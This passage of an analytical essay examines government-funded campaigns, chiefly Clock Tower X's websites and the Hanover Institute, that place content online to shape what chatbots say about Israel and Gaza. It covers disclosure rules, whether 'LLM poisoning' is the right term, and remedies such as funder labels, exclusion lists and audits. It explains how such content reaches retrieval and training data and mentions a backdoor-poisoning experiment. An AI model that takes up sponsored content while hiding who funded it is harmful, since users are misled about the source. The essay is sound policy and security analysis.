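Parscale's main argument is that he hid nothing. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner, saying that his firm's filings disclose the websites and the work. The record largely supports him. Every Parscale site carries the label, Clock Tower X files copies of its material with the Department of Justice, and most of what journalists have reported about the campaign began with those filings. STOIC, the Burke Institute and the Iranian journalists disclosed nothing. Even the Examiner, in a critical article, acknowledged that Parscale and Israel had been more open than many foreign agents.

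The Hanover Institute makes the same argument about its unnamed authors. According to 404 Media, the institute said on its website that accountability "is not anonymous" because the footer and the public register both identify the firm responsible.

Hanover's own record on disclosure is worse than Parscale's. The site at first stated that it had no external funding. After the press exposed it, a new page was added stating that the earlier claim "was true when it was written", according to The Guardian. This is hard to accept because Havas's first invoice for Piro's work, for $900,000, is dated 30 April 2026, and the site went online in August. The statement could be true only if somebody wrote it before the money was agreed and left it in place at the launch, or if it covered the institute but not the firm that runs it. Either way, it would have misled visitors in the first days.

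The Guardian found that Hanover's llms.txt file, the guide for AI systems, was originally a standard file describing Res, the content platform behind the site. Somebody replaced it with one written for Hanover and removed Res's name from the site. Hanover stopped publishing after the first press reports. Exposure therefore seems to have affected the contractors more than any known action by a developer, although IsraelFact.com was publishing several articles a day by September.

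The campaign's defenders also cite accuracy. Parscale said his sites correct "demonstrably false claims" by Iran that news outlets repeat without checking. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, said his firm was hired to "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record". Both statements have a good argument behind them. Governments are entitled to answer accusations, and a chatbot that explains a war without one side's figures gives an incomplete answer. If those figures are hard to find in a ministry's press releases, a readable page with sources could improve the answer.

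This justifies some of the pages but not all. Material that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in May includes the line "If you mess with America, there are consequences", which corrects nothing. The Quincy Institute reported that one article on Parscale's network claims most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. The usual problem on the Hanover site is selection, as with the food figures from the year after the court issued its warrants. Parscale added that his content agrees with long-standing US policy, but that has no bearing on its accuracy.

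Israel's foreign ministry says that Israel does not conduct "influence operations" in the United States and is "scrupulously careful" to follow American law. OpenAI's definition of influence operations requires concealment, so the ministry's denial is defensible for the labelled websites but less so for the text messages from "Friends for Peace". If the term is used in its ordinary sense, the denial is difficult to reconcile with the contractors' own paperwork. Piro registered its work as political activity, which US law defines as work intended to influence American officials or the public. The ministry's claim to follow the law is easier to defend, since no known ruling has found that the websites broke it.

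The last argument is that other governments entered this contest long before Israel. The Washington Free Beacon complains that chatbots rely on Qatari-funded Al Jazeera while avoiding openly pro-Israel outlets. The Free Beacon's own evidence is weak, but FDD's link counts also show heavy use of Al Jazeera. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Фальшивые журналисты и подставной исследовательский центр* (2026), the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed posted comments portraying Israel as an unreliable ally of the United States. Rosenberg made the commercial version of the argument on LinkedIn: "If the models don't understand your story, they'll tell someone else's."

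Defenders can add that chatbots were never neutral. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) reports that tests of leading chatbots found measurable bias against racial, ethnic and religious groups, with large differences between models. Critics who object that the campaign spoils an impartial source therefore have to show that chatbots were impartial.

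This is a strong argument for applying the same rules to all governments' material, but a much weaker one for leaving the funding out of a chatbot's answer. Readers who see a link to Al Jazeera can recognise a well-known broadcaster even if they don't know who funds it, but they can't recognise the Hanover Institute, which had no history before August 2026. If chatbots named the funder of both, they would meet the defenders' complaint about Qatar and the critics' complaint about Israel.

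### The critics' case

The Quincy Institute has done the most to publicise the campaign and makes the boldest claim about it, that it is working. The published tests support only the narrower claim that some chatbots have cited the sites. Another critic, Margaret DeReus, director of the pro-Palestinian Institute for Middle East Understanding, told 404 Media that Israel's propaganda "isn't working" and that no amount of chatbot manipulation could reverse the growth in support for Palestinian freedom. Both can be right if Quincy means chatbots' answers and DeReus means public opinion. But falling polls can't show that chatbot manipulation would be unable to reverse that growth in the future.

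DeReus also called the campaign a "disinformation and propaganda machine". "Propaganda" is the better word, because it covers true statements that a government has chosen and arranged to persuade. "Disinformation" usually means deliberate falsehood, and much of the Hanover site would pass a fact-check.

Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute criticized the campaign on grounds unrelated to chatbots. He told The Guardian that Israeli officials "view what is a political problem as a marketing one", since many Americans object to Israel's policies and not to how it presents them. The decline in support for Israel during the Gaza and Iran wars fits this view. Even if he is right, a campaign could still change what people believe about a particular fact, such as how much food entered Gaza.

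NewsGuard's Alice Lee focused on the Hanover site's appearance, telling Responsible Statecraft that it was "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank", including the generic name and the red, white and blue colours. This is probably the best-supported criticism, because anybody can check it by looking at the site. Hanover has no known staff or legal existence. Its site describes the research it cites as peer-reviewed and academic, yet frequently cites Israel's army and foreign ministry. Almost everything above the footer, where the sponsor is disclosed, suggests an independent institute.

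Real think tanks also take money from governments, as a defender could point out, but they have named researchers with reputations to lose, who can refuse to write something or resign over it. Nobody outside the contractors knows whether Hanover has any such researchers.

Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a US group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, called Israel's efforts "anything but normal lobbying activity". He told the Washington Examiner that he had never known a lobbying interest to manipulate search results. The claim of novelty is doubtful. Companies have tried to manipulate search results for decades, and the Pravda network appeared to be publishing for machines before Parscale signed his contract. Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* also notes that Israel is far from the only user of GEO.

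Holman's broader point is more convincing. Israel combines the websites with direct lobbying, paid influencers and advertising, and Clock Tower X's contract also calls for placing its messages with Salem Media, where Parscale is an executive. Someone who comes across the same claim in a podcast, a text message and a chatbot's answer may think three independent sources have confirmed it, even though one government paid for all of them.

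### Whether "poisoning" is the right word

The Quincy Institute and Responsible Statecraft both report that people call this kind of work "LLM poisoning". That term is wrong for web retrieval, because making a page easier to find does not retrain the model. CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, also draws this distinction.

The answer is less obvious for training data. Defenders might object that labelled and partly accurate text cannot be poison, but in security research poison doesn't have to be false, and text extraction often removes the label before training. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiment ended in gibberish, and they counted as poison because the researchers put them in the training data to change the model's behaviour. Clock Tower X promised "framing results", which shows a similar intention, and its pages did reach Common Crawl.

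That definition of poisoning is too broad to separate Israel's campaign from ordinary publishing. A human rights group that publishes a report hoping future models will learn from it also places text on the web to change what models say, as does a company that corrects its own product page. Cleveland-Stout made nearly the same point when he told The Guardian that even "a guy who owns an ice cream shop" could do this.

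A stronger term than GEO would be justified if the websites hid their sponsor or contained text that affected the model in a way no reader could see, as a backdoor trigger does. Their sponsor is at most partly hidden, and nobody has reported finding hidden text or triggers on them. "Government-funded GEO" describes what Piro and Res advertise without implying anything about the effect on training.

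### The choices developers make

Kate Klonick and Renée DiResta argue that the debate about foreign propaganda and AI-generated junk focuses on what people add to the web. They say much less attention goes to which sources AI systems retrieve, which ones they can reach, and which data only certain companies can use. They describe these as invisible decisions by AI companies that reshape what people see.

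Evidence from other audits supports them. When Ballotpedia's security settings blocked ChatGPT, the chatbot often drew on an obscure site for its voter guides. Most large news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages, and a licensing deal with one newspaper can give a chatbot thousands of articles that its competitors lack. The Hanover site added 124 reports to the vast amount of writing about Gaza already online. A developer that changes its search provider or signs one such deal may alter more answers about the war than Israel's two contractors combined.

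Developers usually choose sources for reasons such as cost, copyright and speed, and no known evidence suggests that any of them did so to favour a side in Gaza. But an unintended slant can mislead users just as much, and it is harder to discover. Anyone can read Clock Tower X's contract in a public register, but there is no public record of why ChatGPT used one passage rather than another.

If critics of Israel's campaign persuade developers to demote more sites as low-quality, the developers gain more of the unseen discretion that Klonick and DiResta worry about. Anthropic's review of sources may well be careful, but outsiders can't tell which sites it has affected.

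### The gap in the disclosure law

FARA forbids a foreign government's agent to "transmit or cause to be transmitted" material for its client without a conspicuous statement of who is behind it. Legislators wrote the law in 1938 with pamphlets in mind. A pamphlet keeps its label when it changes hands, but a chatbot may leave the label out when it repeats material from a web page.

Clock Tower X meets its duty when it puts the label on an Allyvia page. The search company that copies the page and the developer whose chatbot quotes it are not Israel's agents, because neither acts at Israel's request or under its direction. A newspaper that quotes a foreign government's press release doesn't have to print the label either. The chatbot's answer can therefore omit the label without anybody clearly breaking the law.

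A lawyer could counter that the words "cause to be transmitted" cover Clock Tower X's material when a chatbot repeats it without a label. The firm promised results "on GPT conversations", so it intended chatbots to pass on its material, and anyone who knows how retrieval works can foresee that a footer will be lost. The obvious reply is that a chatbot writes new text from several sources and the firm controls none of it. No known court decision or Justice Department guidance settles the matter.

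The department might close part of the gap without regulating developers by deciding that a label at the bottom of a page written for machines is not conspicuous. Agents would then have to name the sponsor near the claims, for example with "according to figures published on behalf of the State of Israel". A chatbot could use IsraelFact.com's plain disclaimer more easily than a legal notice, but only if it retrieves the disclaimer along with the article. Repeating the label in every paragraph would irritate human readers, and the chatbot could still leave it out.

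A law requiring developers to include the label in chatbot answers would reach further. It would also raise free-speech objections in the United States, because the government would be dictating part of what a company publishes, and it would need a rule for answers that combine a sponsored passage with several others. News coverage of the campaign mentions no investigation, regulation or bill that deals with any of this.

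Incident databases have reacted faster than officials. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026) records the Hanover site on the basis of two news reports. It names OpenAI and Perplexity as alleged developers of a system that Piro, Havas and the Israeli government "deployed". That is a poor description, because Piro published web pages and OpenAI's and Perplexity's own chatbots found them. The database's standard form suits cases where whoever causes the harm also runs the AI system, which is not true of GEO.

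The OECD monitor's entry on Parscale's campaign classifies it as an incident on the grounds that it "directly affected" chatbots' outputs and so harmed communities. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD warns that it does not represent the organisation's views. The OECD defines an incident as involving harm that has happened, and a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to harm. The campaign looks more like a hazard, because there are only a few citations and no measured effect on anyone's beliefs. Both databases are useful for finding press reports, but an entry in either is not further evidence that the campaign worked.

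### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to show the funder beside the citation. Journalists have identified thirteen websites (eleven run by Clock Tower X, plus Hanover and IsraelFact.com), and public filings identify the sponsor. A developer could check links against this list and add "funded by the Israeli government" whenever one matches. The information would remain available, and the developer would not have to judge whether it is true. GDI takes a similar position on state-linked sources.

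Labels beside links don't work when a chatbot gives no links. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used. In such cases, the chatbot would have to name the funder in the text of its answer. Neither method would work for text learned in training. Simple labels may also do little to protect users, as the experiment on chatbot transparency found, so a short explanation would probably work better than a symbol.

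Exclusion lists are a stronger measure, but GDI's test on Claude did not make clear whether they improve the answers. Lists also need constant additions. Hanover stopped publishing in mid-August, and within weeks IsraelFact.com had more than 100 articles that no list would have covered.

There is a stronger objection to exclusion in Israel's case. GDI proposes listing sites that belong to "known malicious state actors", and a developer listing Russian sites can rely partly on government sanctions. But the United States regards Israel as an ally and has not sanctioned its contractors. A US company that blocked their sites but not other governments' would be taking a political position. Blocking them would also remove accurate pages, including Hanover's report that contradicts Netanyahu about foreign money in universities.

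Developers could instead limit how quickly new websites appear in answers about contested subjects. A 60-day delay would have kept nearly all the Hanover reports out of the answers that Politico saw in August. It would not have affected the Parscale sites, which had been publishing for about nine months when Drop Site tested them. Patient operators could wait out such a delay; the Burke Institute's promoters registered its website 18 months before OpenAI exposed them.

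A more selective rule might flag sites that are new, have no named authors and publish many long reports a day. But government-funded fronts are rare, so even an accurate filter would flag mostly legitimate sites. Suppose 10,000 new websites write about a conflict in a year and 20 of them are fronts. A filter that catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 18 fronts and 499 legitimate sites, some of them run by local journalists or new aid groups. Such a filter is useful for choosing which sites a person should review, but using it to block sites automatically would exclude far too many legitimate ones.

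Developers could filter the thirteen addresses out of their training data in minutes, and a model cannot absorb text it never receives. But copies on other sites would remain, as would every sponsored site that nobody has identified yet. A model that has seen no propaganda may also be worse at recognising it. Developers could instead keep the pages and insert the sponsor's name at the start of each one, so that the model learns the claim together with its source. This would restore the label lost during text extraction, but developers would have to test whether the model then mentions the sponsor to users.

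Without published audits, all of these measures depend on trusting developers. A company could report every quarter how often its chatbot cited each registered foreign agent, how often it named the sponsor, and which sites it had blocked. Audits would need to ask each question several times, because a chatbot's answers can vary. GDI asked Mistral's model the question about the village of Volnoye eight times and got four kinds of answer, ranging from a statement that no evidence supported the Russian claim to a plain assertion that it was true.

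Publishing audits carries a risk, because the contractors would read them too. Piro already advertises that it measures citations and revises its pages accordingly, and a public list of the questions on which Hanover did well would make that measurement unnecessary. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing totals for each source, keeping the exact questions secret and letting an independent auditor check them.

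### Which governments' media would count

Someone has to decide what counts as a government's media before labelling or listing it, and earlier attempts have gone badly. In April 2023 Twitter labelled NPR "US state-affiliated media", a term it had used for Russia's RT. NPR, which received only a small part of its budget from the federal government, stopped posting there. Researchers also disagree. FDD's list of state-aligned outlets includes media from Saudi Arabia and Egypt but none from Israel, and the database that Li and colleagues used changed its grade for the US government's own broadcasters.

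Much of the disagreement comes from using one label for both who funds an outlet and whether the government controls what it publishes. Funding is usually on record, but assessing control takes judgement, and the answer would differ for the BBC, Al Jazeera and RT. A chatbot could state the funding in every case and leave the judgement about control to outside researchers who publish their criteria. If developers made both decisions privately, they would add to the choices about sources that they already make without disclosing them.

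Developers could use the existing FARA register to identify government-funded sites, since it covers agents of every foreign government and relies on their own declarations. But it misses media that operate entirely abroad and agents who illegally fail to register. A developer that blocked all registered sites would block Allyvia and Hanover but leave Iran's invented journalists in the results. Other governments would learn that disclosure gets a site removed. Developers could avoid punishing disclosure by labeling sites whose sponsors declare themselves and blocking only those whose sponsors conceal who they are.
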